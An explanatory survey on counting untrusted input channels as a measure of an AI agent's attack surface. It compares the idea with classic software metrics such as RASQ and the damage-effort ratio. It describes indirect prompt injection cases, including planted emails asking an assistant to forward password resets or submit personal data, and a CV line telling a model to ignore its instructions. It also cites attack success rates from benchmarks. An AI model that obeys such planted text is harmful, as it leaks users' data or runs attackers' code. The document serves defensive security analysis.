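# Counting untrusted input channels as a measure of an AI agent's attack surface

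## Agents, untrusted input and the idea of an attack surface

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. It may read its user's email, search the web, open files and run programs, and much of the text it takes in comes from people the user doesn't know. That text can contain instructions that an attacker wrote for the agent, and language models sometimes follow them. Security engineers use the term attack surface for all the ways an attacker can send data into a system or take data out of it, and their standard advice is to keep it small. The simplest way to quantify an agent's attack surface is to count the channels through which outsiders' text reaches it. Whether that count tracks risk depends on how agents work.

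### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, runs through. Other agents follow the same pattern. A program wrapped around the model combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools into a prompt. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one, and generates more tokens, which the software turns back into text. That text is either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces an answer. Everything in the prompt at a given step is the agent's context.

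An office assistant built this way might read email, web pages, local files, a group chat and code repositories (online stores where programmers share software). It can also see its user's private files, send email and run code. Suppose the user asks it to answer any urgent mail from that morning. The model requests a call that fetches the inbox, the program fetches twelve messages and adds them to the context, and the model then requests a call that sends a reply. The model only produces text, and the program acts on it, so anything that influences the text also influences what happens to the mailbox. By the time the model requests the second call, strangers may have written most of its context.

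Untrusted text also stays in the model's context. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the conversation history carries over into the user's next request. A message that the assistant fetched at its third step is therefore still in the context at the thirtieth, when the model produces a command to run. When a conversation exceeds the model's context limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which may or may not omit a sentence planted by an attacker.

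### Why outside text can act as an instruction

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Many websites insert what a visitor types into a database query written in SQL, and for years attackers could type fragments of SQL into a web form and have the database execute them. Parameterised queries ended this by fixing the command in advance, so the database engine never reads the visitor's input as part of it. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models can't be protected in the same way. A model predicts the next token from the text so far and has no separate internal category for commands. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application.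 The model receives that line in the same sequence of text as the recruiter's request.

Developers wrap each piece of text in tags that mark its role, such as system instructions, user message or tool output, and train models to rank the roles. Models are supposed to treat tool output as information, never as commands. But the tags are only more tokens in the same stream, and models follow the ranking only because of training, since no separate mechanism enforces it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activations to detect which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. Style had more influence than the tags, so text that sounded like a user's message was treated as one even inside tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this measured role confusion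 was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

People disagree about how far training can close this gap. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. OpenAI is more hopeful. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and it expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. Both still advise designers to assume that some attacks will get through. The same planted instruction may work on one run and fail on the next, so it is natural to describe a model's weakness as the rate at which it follows such instructions.

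### Prompt injection, channels, sources and sinks

Prompt injection is an attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted text with a prompt from a more trusted party. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types in the malicious instruction. In indirect prompt injection, as described by the US standards institute NIST (2025), a third party plants the instruction in a resource the system will read, and the user is often the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, showing that text planted where an application would retrieve it could take control of the application remotely. They demonstrated the attack on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and foresaw personal assistants that would read an attacker's email and send out private data in response.

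Such an email can be very plain. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines one that greets the assistant, claims its owner's approval, and asks it to forward his password-reset messages and then delete them. Real ones have become subtler. Outside researchers reported to OpenAI an email from 2025 that reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It asks for an employee's name and address among ordinary action items, and says the assistant has full authorization to submit them to a compliance system. A filter that looks for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would miss it. In OpenAI's testing, the email worked half the time with one user request.

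An untrusted input channel, or channel for short, is a path by which text that an outsider can write or alter enters the agent's context. Papers often call it an injection surface. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a benchmark for injection attacks, lists channels including email messages, group-chat messages, local files, web pages, repository contents and responses from other software services. The user's own request and the developer's standing instructions are not channels in this sense, since no outsider writes them.

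In the analysis of ordinary programs, a source is a point where untrusted data enters, and a sink is an action that can do harm, such as sending an email or running code. OpenAI's engineers observe that an attacker needs both. In *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, Hossain and Haldar (2026) define the two terms precisely for agents, using the log of everything an agent does. Sources are log entries that carry outside content, such as a fetched document, and sinks are calls to any tool on a fixed list. In their main test, two of the agent's seven tools were on the list, one for sending email and one for creating a report. Because the list is fixed beforehand, nothing an attacker writes can change what counts as a sink.

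The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends on what the tester counts as an attempt and as a success. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, stress that the presence of an injection is different from the success of an attack. A model that quotes a planted instruction, translates it or warns the user about it has not followed it. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the planted text affected what the agent did and the attacker's goal was met. The first condition prevents the agent's ordinary mistakes from being counted as successful attacks.

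The choice of denominator can matter as much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Entrants made 271,588 distinct attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for scoring, and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of scored submissions, and the paper uses the lower figure. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. Zhao and colleagues' test had no such condition, so the two sets of rates measure different things. Neither measures how often agents are attacked in ordinary use. Entrants could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers rarely know. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is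 within a single turn.

### A sixth channel

The office assistant has five channels: email, web pages, local files, the group chat and code repositories. People already run similar agents. For their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues set up OpenClaw, a widely used agent, on a rented server with a live Gmail account, three chat services, a browser, a folder of files and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. If the office assistant's owner now connects a sixth channel, how much riskier does the assistant become, and what would we need to know to answer that?

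Adding a sixth untrusted input channel to an agent that has five raises the count by a fifth, but this measures the growth in attack surface only if all channels are alike. The sixth channel could be a calendar that accepts invitations from anybody, or a price list that a single known supplier updates once a month, and few people would call them equally dangerous. The count leaves out how easily an outsider can write to the channel, how often the model follows instructions placed there, and what the agent can then do.

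A channel's exposure is how easily people can write to it and how often they do so with hostile intent. Anyone who knows an address can send an email to it. A web page is easy to publish, but the attacker then has to wait for the agent to visit. For this reason, Greshake and colleagues separated injections that an attacker actively delivers from those that depend on retrieval. Only members can write to the group chat. Exposure also depends on the work the agent does. In a scenario from *SoK*, a survey of agents' attack surfaces (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's introductory file telling any AI to download and run a program. The user never chose to read that file, and an assistant that worked only on its owner's code would not have opened it.

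The attack success rate is the share of planted instructions that the model follows. It depends on the channel as well as the model. Zhao and colleagues found that a single model's rate could range from 0% on one channel to 100% on another. An average over all channels would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for the calendar or the price list.

The harm a planted instruction can do depends on the agent's sinks. If the office assistant could only show text to its user, the instruction might still make it produce a false summary, which can itself be harmful. But the assistant can also read private files and send email, so the instruction can make it leak those files. Because it can run code, the instruction can also make it install malware. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

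Unlike the other factors, this third one is the same for all channels by default. Text from the price list and text from the calendar enter the same context, and either can lead to the same tool calls. Connecting a sixth channel opens one more route to every sink the assistant already has. Giving the assistant a new sink, such as the power to make payments, increases the possible harm from every channel without changing the channel count. Designers can limit what each channel can trigger. David C cites a proposal, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model handling text from some party should keep only that party's privileges. An assistant built on that rule could read a stranger's invitation but could not run code while doing so, and the possible harm would differ from channel to channel.

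A measure that answers the question about the sixth channel has to be built from these three parts. In the simplest version they multiply:

expected harm from a channel = hostile attempts that reach the agent × share that succeed × average harm of a success

Some invented figures show how far expected harm can depart from a count of channels. Suppose the calendar receives 200 planted invitations a year and the model follows 1% of them, which makes two successful attacks a year. Suppose also that someone tampers with the price list once in ten years, and that the model follows the planted instruction half the time because it appears among figures from a regular supplier. That makes one successful attack in twenty years. If an attack through either channel can use the same tools, the calendar adds forty times as much expected harm even though its attack success rate is fifty times lower, so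 ranking the channels by success rate alone would put them in the wrong order.

Earlier metrics also use weights of this kind, including the classic attack surface metrics for ordinary software. For agents, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) measures sinks, counting the medium- and high-risk tools that an agent can see at each step. It adds a second, weighted total because a plain count treats transferring funds the same as updating a calendar event. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a broader score, R = f(E, F, I, D, O), where the letters stand for exposure, the attacker's feasibility, impact, the maturity of the defences, and observability. The number of external channels is one component of exposure. The formula doesn't specify how the variables combine, and some of them overlap with the three factors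 above, because a good filter lowers the share of attacks that succeed and a monitored log limits the harm when one does.

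## Attack surface metrics for ordinary software

Microsoft faced a similar question in the early 2000s, when it was putting more effort into security and wanted to know whether a new release of Windows was safer than the last. Counting bugs was a poor guide because it leaves out undiscovered bugs and counts a trivial bug the same as a disastrous one. Counting a product's appearances in public security bulletins ignores how owners set up their machines, and an attacker can't use a flaw in a service that the owner has switched off.

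In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Michael Howard, Jon Pincus and Jeannette Wing proposed counting the features of a running system that give attackers an opportunity, such as an open network connection or an enabled guest account. Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, had already listed 17 such features and used them to score several versions of Windows. Pincus and Wing added three more and placed the score in a general model of attacks.

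### Twenty attack vectors in Windows

Howard called these features attack vectors. Some are connections, such as sockets, the endpoints at which a program listens for network traffic. Some are programs, chiefly the services that run in the background. Others are accounts, or stored data with weak protection, such as a folder that everybody may change. The three that Pincus and Wing added concern whether the browser and the mail program will run scripts and components that arrive inside a page or a message. Every instance of a feature has a weight:

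| Feature | Weight of each instance |
|---|---|
| Open socket | 1.0 |
| Endpoint for remote procedure calls | 0.9 |
| Anonymous remote session | 0.9 |
| Named pipe (a connection between programs) | 0.8 |
| Service | 0.4, plus 0.8 if on by default, plus 0.9 if run as administrator |
| Web server handler or filter | 1.0 |
| Dynamic web page | 0.6 |
| Web directory that allows programs to run | 1.0 |
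| User account | 0.7, plus 0.9 if an administrator, plus 0.9 if a guest |
| Shared folder, file or registry key under everybody's full control | 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 |
| Browser or mail program that runs a given kind of script | 1.0 |

The Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ) is the sum of these weights over everything on the machine. A service that is on by default, runs as administrator and listens on one socket adds 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.1. Running it under an ordinary account lowers that to 2.2, and disabling it removes the whole amount.

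Howard set the weights by judgement, from his knowledge of Windows and past attacks on it. They combine two of the factors that matter for an agent's channels, exposure and potential harm. A named pipe gets 0.8 and a socket gets 1.0 because outsiders can't usually reach a pipe over the internet. The extra 0.9 for administrator rights reflects the harm an attacker could do after taking over the service. The weights don't include the chance that an attack works, and Howard and colleagues considered it an advantage that their approach needs no probabilities.

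Adding the terms separately makes the score easy to compute but leaves out how they interact. A socket adds 1.0 regardless of which account runs the service behind it, although an attacker gains far more from a socket that leads to a service running as administrator. It would be the same mistake to give web pages a fixed weight whether or not the agent reading them can run code.

Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server, IIS, scored 598.3. Windows 2000 scored 342.2 with its default settings, which included IIS, and Windows Server 2003 scored lower still. Adding IIS raised the score of NT 4.0 sharply but that of Server 2003 only slightly. Howard and colleagues also applied Microsoft's checklists for tightening security, which lowered the score of NT 4.0 by a third, to 395.4, and that of Windows 2000 by about a tenth, to 305.1.

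These differences fit what happened when the Code Red and Nimda worms spread. NT machines with IIS were at far greater risk than those without it, and machines set up according to the checklists escaped Code Red. Many owners of Windows 2000 machines that the worms hit hadn't known they were running IIS. But Howard chose his weights after both worms had spread, and with past attacks in mind, so the agreement is weak evidence that the score could have predicted either worm.

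Howard and colleagues were careful about interpreting the total, because it adds sockets, accounts and files, which have no common unit. A system with many open sockets and no badly protected files can get the same total as one with the reverse, though the two are open to quite different attacks. The researchers preferred to compare one class at a time, and to say that a system is safer because it runs fewer services by default. The score also applies only to a particular configuration, so it goes out of date as the owner turns features on. They warned against comparing Windows with Linux, because both the lists of vectors and the attackers would differ. By these rules, it is reasonable to compare an office assistant before and after its owner connects a calendar, but much harder to justify comparing it with a coding agent.

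### Carriers and eval functions

Howard and colleagues describe a typical worm or virus attack in three steps. The attacker sends code to the target inside other data, a program on the target extracts the code, and an interpreter runs it. They call the outer data a carrier, with email messages as one example, and whatever runs the code an eval function. Browsers, mail programs and scripting engines are all eval functions. Much ordinary security advice fits this scheme. Turning off macros removes an eval function for one type of data, and blocking attachments in Outlook keeps executable data from reaching the remaining eval functions.

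A language model inside an agent resembles an eval function for text, though this is an inference, since Howard and colleagues were writing about conventional programs. When the office assistant reads an email with a planted instruction, the email is the carrier, the instruction is the code, and the model and the program around it together act as the interpreter. The analogy is imperfect because a scripting engine runs every valid script, while a model follows a planted instruction only some of the time.

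Older defences, such as disabling macros and filtering attachments by file type, transfer badly to AI agents. Most documents are still useful with macros off, but an agent can't do its job without interpreting text. A mail filter can recognise an attachment as a program from its file type, but there is no equivalent way to tell whether a sentence informs the agent or redirects it.

One of their worked examples is a flaw that Microsoft patched in 2002 in the Windows component that displays web pages. The component failed to check the length of an embedded object and would run code hidden in an object longer than 512 bytes. An attacker could exploit the flaw by luring the victim to a web page or by emailing the same page, because the browser and the mail program both relied on that component. A single patch closed both routes. An agent's channels likewise all lead to one model, though the model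 may be more vulnerable on some channels than on others.

### Entry points, exit points and a theorem

Howard's method depended on his own expertise. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, describe applying it to four versions of Linux. They searched public security bulletins and found 14 kinds of feature that attackers often used, but they had no systematic way to choose weights, so they weighted every feature equally and counted instances. Debian's count was lower than Red Hat's, which matched the two systems' reputations. Anyone who counts an agent's channels without measuring them has much the same problem, because they have no systematic basis for giving some channels more weight than others.

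In *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) looked for a definition that a programmer could apply without being an expert on past attacks. They started from a program's methods, the functions that make up its code. An entry point is a method that receives data from outside the system. A method is a direct entry point if an outsider calls it, if it reads stored data, or if it calls another system and gets a reply. It is an indirect entry point if another entry point passes outside data to it. In a web server, the method that accepts a user's login details is a direct entry point, and the method in the authentication module that checks them is an indirect one. Exit points are methods that send data out, for example by writing to a log.

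The attack surface is the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M is the set of entry and exit points, C the set of channels and I the set of untrusted data items. Channels in this theory are connections such as sockets and pipes, which is a narrower meaning than an agent's untrusted input channels. Untrusted data items are files, cookies, database records and other stored data that both the attacker and the system can use. For the office assistant's email, the tool that fetches messages would be an entry point, the link to the mail server a channel, and an attachment saved to disk an untrusted data item.

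System A's attack surface is defined as larger than system B's if each of A's three sets contains everything in B's and at least one contains something more. Then, all else being equal, attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B), meaning every potential attack on B is also possible on A, and A allows at least one that B doesn't. The proof is that A can perform any sequence of actions that B can, and A's extra method appears in at least one sequence that B can't perform.

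The office assistant with six channels contains the one with five, so by the same reasoning the sixth channel allows new attacks. The theorem doesn't show how many, or whether anybody will try them. Its definition of a potential attack covers any sequence of actions in which the system takes in or gives out data, including innocent use. The theorem also applies only where one surface contains the other. If the owner disconnects the code repositories and connects a calendar, neither version of the assistant contains the other, so the theorem can't be used to rank them.

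### Damage divided by effort

Manadhata and Wing needed numbers to compare systems when neither system's attack surface contains the other's. In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) reject a plain count as misleading because it treats all resources as equal. They instead weight each resource by its damage potential-effort ratio, the harm an attacker can do through it divided by the effort of getting access to it. They estimate harm from a method's privileges, a connection's protocol or a data item's type, and effort from the access rights an attacker needs. They measure the whole system with three separate sums, one each for methods, connections and data items.

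They measured two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, and two file transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. On their scale for the mail servers, a method scores 5 for harm if it runs as root, the account with full control of the machine, and 3 if it runs with an ordinary user's privileges. Effort is 1 if the attacker needs no login and 3 if the attacker must log in as a user. A method that runs as root and needs no login therefore has a weight of 5/1 = 5, while one that runs with a user's privileges after a login has a weight of 3/3 = 1. The published results were:

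| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus 2.2.10 | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD 1.2.10 | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Two of the totals for methods don't match the counts and weights printed beside them. Courier's method sum is 56 × 5/1 + 31 × 5/3 + 142 × 3/3 = 473.67, and the same calculation for ProFTPD gives 322.00. Neither correction changes a ranking. The totals are also underestimates, because the authors had no tool for finding indirect entry points. They identified only some of these points in the mail servers and none in the file servers.

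Cyrus has the smaller attack surface in methods and data items, but Courier has the smaller one in channels because Cyrus opens an extra port where users edit their mail filters. The paper leaves the choice to the administrator, who should compare methods if worried about an attacker gaining control of the machine, or data items if worried about stored mail.

The authors chose the numbers for harm and effort by judgement, so they checked how much the results depended on them. They varied the gap between successive privilege levels from 1 to 20, and did the same for access rights. Courier scored higher than Cyrus for almost all combinations, because it has over 50% more entry and exit points. The two file servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, have similar numbers of methods, and which one scored higher depended on the gaps. With a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and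 Wu-FTPD 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD scored 1785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1672.1.

So a large difference in counts decides the comparison, and the weights decide it only when the counts are close. The paper recommends a medium gap for privileges and a medium or high one for access rights, so that both have some influence on the result. This convention is sensible, but it isn't evidence of how much more harm an attacker does as root.

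### The missing probability

Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing compare their sums to the standard formula for risk, which multiplies each event's probability by its consequence and adds up the results. In their version, the damage potential-effort ratio replaces the consequence, and the probability is the chance that a method contains an exploitable flaw. Since nobody can predict this chance well for ordinary code, they set it to 1 for every resource. They defend this as caution, because a method with no known flaw today may turn out to have one later.

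The classic weight divides harm by effort, which covers two of the three factors in the formula for an agent's channels. Effort is a rough substitute for the number of hostile attempts, on the assumption that easier access attracts more of them. The classic weight fixes the third factor, the share of attempts that succeed, at 100%. This is harder to justify for an agent, because testers can measure that share for each channel, and Zhao and colleagues found that it varies enormously.

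Manadhata and colleagues also describe a case where their measure contradicts intuition. Suppose system A has 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, and system B has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. A has the larger total, yet they consider A intuitively more secure. They attribute the contradiction to an extreme event, one whose consequences far exceed those of the others. Plain sums work badly for such events, and risk analysts have separate methods for them. Manadhata and colleagues don't expect the case to come up, because they compare only similar systems with similar ratios.

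The weights of methods in the four servers run only from 1 to 5, so the issue could hardly arise in their data. That narrow range comes from the scale. Root scores 5 and an ordinary user 3, but the measurements don't show that an attacker with full control of a machine does only five-thirds as much harm as one with a user's account. An agent's channels can differ even more, as with the invented calendar and price list. Whether harm from several channels should add up at all is a separate question.

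### Testing the metric on experts, bulletins and patches

A number can describe a system accurately without predicting what will happen to it. Manadhata and Wing give the example of lines of code, which measure a program's length and are predictive only when someone uses them to forecast its complexity. Their own metric is meant both to measure and to predict, and they tested the two uses separately.

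Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators by email about their way of measuring attack surface. Nearly all agreed that methods (95%), channels (95%) and data items (85%) were the right things to count, and 70% agreed that the damage potential-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource. But only 45% thought that a connection's protocol indicates the harm an attacker can do through it, and the same share thought so of a data item's type. Those who disagreed argued that the harm depends on the method that processes the data, so a file and a cookie are equally attractive to an attacker. Manadhata and colleagues accepted that it might be better to give all channels and data items the same damage potential. For an agent, this argument would mean that the harm depends on the tools, and that a channel should be rated only on its exposure and the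 success rate of attacks through it.

The second test used 110 Microsoft security bulletins from 2004 to 2006, which yielded 202 observations. All 202 mentioned a method that the attacker had to use, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Microsoft rated flaws as more severe when the method had higher privileges and as less severe when the attacker needed more access rights. Both findings match the metric's assumptions. But Microsoft bases its severity ratings on the impact of a flaw and the difficulty of exploiting it, which are very close to damage and effort, so the result shows that two groups of experts reason alike rather than that attackers prefer resources with high ratios of damage to effort.

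The 2007 paper acknowledges that particular results, such as the comparison of the file servers, hadn't been validated, and describes a plan to compare scores with real attacks. By 2011 Manadhata and Wing had instead examined patches in open source software. They reasoned that a patch that removes an exploitable flaw lowers a system's risk, so it should also lower the score, and a majority of the patches in programs such as Firefox and ProFTPD did. This is some evidence that a program's score falls when its risk does, but it doesn't show whether a program with twice the score of another suffers more attacks.

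They also point to worms that didn't affect some versions of Windows. Sasser exploited a flaw in an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the same interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 to reduce the attack surface, and the worm didn't affect that version. This is a good argument for closing openings, but nobody would have needed the total score to see that the restriction helped.

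### Which openings attackers used

*Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others* (2014), by Nayak, Marino and colleagues at the University of Maryland and the security company Symantec, measures attack surface using real attacks. The team analysed nearly 300 million reports that Symantec's intrusion protection software had sent from 6.3 million computers over four years. They matched each reported attack to a known flaw and checked whether the computer had the vulnerable product installed. They define the exercised attack surface as the number of distinct flaws that attackers tried to exploit on a given computer in a given month.

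Attackers had used only about 15% of the known flaws in Windows, Internet Explorer, Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader, and no more than 35% in any one version of these products. They also used some flaws far more than others. The flaw behind the Conficker worm accounted for 17.9 million attacks on Windows, and the next most popular Windows flaw for about 56,000. The number of exploited flaws also did not show which product was most at risk. Attackers had exploited 73 flaws in Internet Explorer 6 and 29 in Adobe Reader 9, but attacks through the browser hit 3.5% of the computers that had it, while attacks through Reader 9 hit 24.2% of the computers that had it.

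Nayak and colleagues also grouped computers by which of three applications they had, leaving out flaws in Windows itself. This is close to a test of counting, with installed programs in place of channels:

| Applications installed | Number | Average flaws attacked per computer per month |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Internet Explorer | 1 | 0.00125 |
| Reader | 1 | 0.02823 |
| Internet Explorer and Office | 2 | 0.00068 |
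| Internet Explorer and Reader | 2 | 0.03009 |
| Office and Reader | 2 | 0.03130 |
| All three | 3 | 0.03195 |

Among computers with one application, the average varied more than a thousandfold. Computers with all three applications had triple the count of those with Reader alone, but their average was only 13% higher. Computers with both Internet Explorer and Office had a lower average than those with Internet Explorer alone. Office presumably didn't cause this difference. The computers had different owners, whose habits may explain it, since exposure depends on how people use a system as well as on what it contains.

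The exercised attack surface of Reader fell by three orders of magnitude between versions 9 and 10, even though version 10 still opened files from untrusted sources. Nayak and colleagues think the likely cause is a sandbox that Adobe added, which contains malicious code after it starts to run. *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces* (Dumitraș, 2014), a summary by one of the study's co-authors, notes a similar improvement with Internet Explorer 7. That release added a sandbox and also removed several old components to reduce the attack surface, so the data don't show how much each change contributed.

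Reducing the attack surface still had value. Of the ten Windows flaws that attackers used most, six were in components that an owner could turn off. Excluding Conficker, turning them off would have prevented 67.3% of those attacks, though owners would have lost the components' functions. But Nayak and colleagues argue that a smaller surface isn't always safer, because adding a security mechanism can enlarge the surface and still make the system safer. A filter that scans an agent's incoming mail would be an example, since it also reads text from strangers.

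The study is limited to attempts that Symantec's software blocked on computers whose owners had installed it, and it doesn't cover flaws that nobody had discovered. In *A Survey on Security Metrics*, Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) make the more basic objection that attackers may next strike a part of the surface they ignored in the past, so a measure built on past attacks may not suit decisions about the future. They agree that the ordinary attack surface metric also needs caution, and write that defenders would like a way to predict which interfaces attackers will use in the near future.

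The unevenness, at least, seems to appear in other data too. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites an analysis of 20 flaws that attackers had exploited before any fix existed, in which two accounted for millions of attacks and most of the others for a few dozen. The security firm VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had so far used about 1% of the flaws catalogued with 2025 identifiers. That figure covers all products and a much shorter period, so it doesn't show that the share has fallen from 15%.

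### Past the perimeter

Other researchers used the attack surface to find dangerous code within a single program. Manadhata and Wing had no automatic way to follow data beyond the first method that received it. In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015), Theisen, Herzig and colleagues got around this by using crash reports. When a program crashes, the system can save a stack trace, a list of the functions active at that moment. They reasoned that if a user's action led to the crash, then users can reach all the code on the list, and so can attackers. They collected traces from Windows 8, left out crashes caused by faulty hardware, and marked every binary (a compiled program file) that appeared in a trace as part of the attack surface.

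The marked files made up 48.4% of all binaries and contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities, about twice what an even spread would give. Crashes in the kernel, the core of the operating system, were more informative. The 7.1% of binaries they marked contained 40.6% of the vulnerabilities. An existing statistical model that predicts which files contain vulnerabilities also did better when applied only to marked code. It found 5% of the vulnerable source files, up from 2%, and 69% of its warnings were correct, up from 50%.

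Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one system and had no complete map of its attack surface to check against. They could also test only against known vulnerabilities, which may favour code that people had already examined closely. The method also classed half of all binaries as exposed, which is a lot of code. Still, it used observations of the running system to find where untrusted input goes, so no expert had to draw up a list.

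In *Beyond the Attack Surface* (2016), Munaiah and Meneely argued that counting a program's entry points overlooks how its parts are connected inside. They compared a program to a castle in which several passages meet in an inner courtyard. Rebuilding the interior can change the attackers' route without changing the gates. Similarly, one new function call deep in a program can connect two previously separate parts.

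Proximity and risky walk are two metrics based on a program's call graph, a map of which functions call which. Proximity is the average number of steps from a function to the program's entry points, exit points or dangerous system calls. Risky walk uses PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's ranking of web pages. It models an attacker who tends to start at an entry or exit point, moves at random from function to function, and occasionally starts again. A function's score is the probability of finding the attacker there.

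They tested both metrics on 16 releases of FFmpeg, a program for converting video, and 7 releases of Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. Developers later fixed vulnerabilities in 280 functions of FFmpeg and 1,705 of Wireshark. In 15 of the FFmpeg releases and all 7 Wireshark releases, these functions tended to be closer to the entry points than other functions. They also tended to have higher risky walk scores in 13 FFmpeg releases and all 7 Wireshark releases, though the difference was mostly small for individual functions.

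Predicting which functions were vulnerable was much harder. Adding the new metrics to a model based on code size and the number of calls improved a combined accuracy score by 36% for FFmpeg and 27% for Wireshark, but only 1.6% of the functions it flagged in FFmpeg and 3.3% in Wireshark were vulnerable. Flagging whole files was more precise, at 11% for FFmpeg and 18% for Wireshark. Munaiah and Meneely argue that functions are quicker to check, since an average FFmpeg function has 30 lines and an average file has 306. If the flagged code is of average length, a reviewer of FFmpeg would read about 1,900 lines for each vulnerable function found and about 2,700 for each vulnerable file, so flagging functions has a modest advantage.

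These metrics have little to measure in a simple agent. In FFmpeg or Wireshark, input may pass through many functions before it reaches a dangerous one, and that distance gives some indication of risk. In the office assistant, all channels feed one context, so every source is equally close to every sink unless the designer has put something between them.

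## What counts as one untrusted channel

Anyone who counts an agent's channels has to decide what one channel is. The office assistant's email could count as a single channel. It could also count as one channel for each tool that reads mail, each group of people who can send it, or each part of a message that the sender fills in.

Researchers count channels in different ways. *PI-Hunter* (2026), which describes a system for finding injections hidden in an agent's surroundings, treats every tool or interface as one source, so a function that searches the calendar is one source. The *INFUSE* benchmark (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had only one tool, a command line, which they used to read files, install packages and contact other services. Such an agent has one channel if each tool counts as a channel. But *INFUSE* sorts what the agent reads into 12 types, including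 log files, error messages and repository metadata, and the places where an attacker can plant text into five.

### One assistant, four totals

The office assistant's totals vary just as much. The tools and fields below are hypothetical but typical. The group chat belongs to the user's own team, and issues are the bug reports and requests that people post on a code repository.

| Source | Tools that read it | Who can write to it | Fields that carry free text |
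|---|---|---|---|
| Email | search inbox, open message, open attachment | public, colleagues | sender's name, subject, body, attachment name, attachment contents |
| Web pages | search, open page | public | title, visible text, image descriptions |
| Local files | list folder, open file | public, colleagues | file name, contents |
| Group chat | read messages | colleagues | member's name, message |
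| Code repositories | open file, read change history, read issues | public, maintainers | file name, file contents, change notes, issue title, issue text |
| Total: 5 | 11 | 3 different groups | 17 |

The unit also determines how much a new channel seems to add. Suppose the calendar comes with two tools and four text fields, and the supplier's price list with one of each:

| Unit | Before | With the calendar | With the price list |
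|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Tool | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Group of writers | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Field | 17 | 21 | 18 |

If we count channels by who can write to them, the calendar adds none, because the public could already reach the assistant, while the price list adds a third. But in the earlier invented figures, the calendar added forty times as much expected harm as the price list, so counting by writers ranks the two in the wrong order.

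Tools are the easiest unit to count but probably the least informative. Many agents now connect to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a program called an MCP server offers an agent a set of tools. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) lists the number of tools in 20 popular servers. One for Google Workspace has 114, one for GitHub 41 and one for Slack 12. An agent connected to all three would have 167 tools, while an agent with a command line could reach the same services with a single tool.

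Counting fields is laborious, but it finds channels that counting by other units misses. Zhang and colleagues built MCPSEC, a system that uses only a tool's published description to identify which parts of its output an attacker could have written. They compared it with an AI reviewer that judged each tool as a whole. On 95 tools that the researchers had confirmed as vulnerable, MCPSEC missed one and the reviewer missed 14. The reviewer had classified operations such as merging a proposed code change or looking up a user's profile as trusted interactions with the platform, but the tools return change titles and profile biographies written by strangers.

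In these tests, a tool counted as vulnerable if an attacker's text could reach the model's context in a form that could still work as an instruction, whether or not any model obeyed it. This is close to the definition of an untrusted input channel. Of the 177 tools sampled, 95 were vulnerable in this sense, which doesn't mean that 95 were successfully attacked. The researchers don't treat the other 82 as safe, because some couldn't be tested ethically or in practice.

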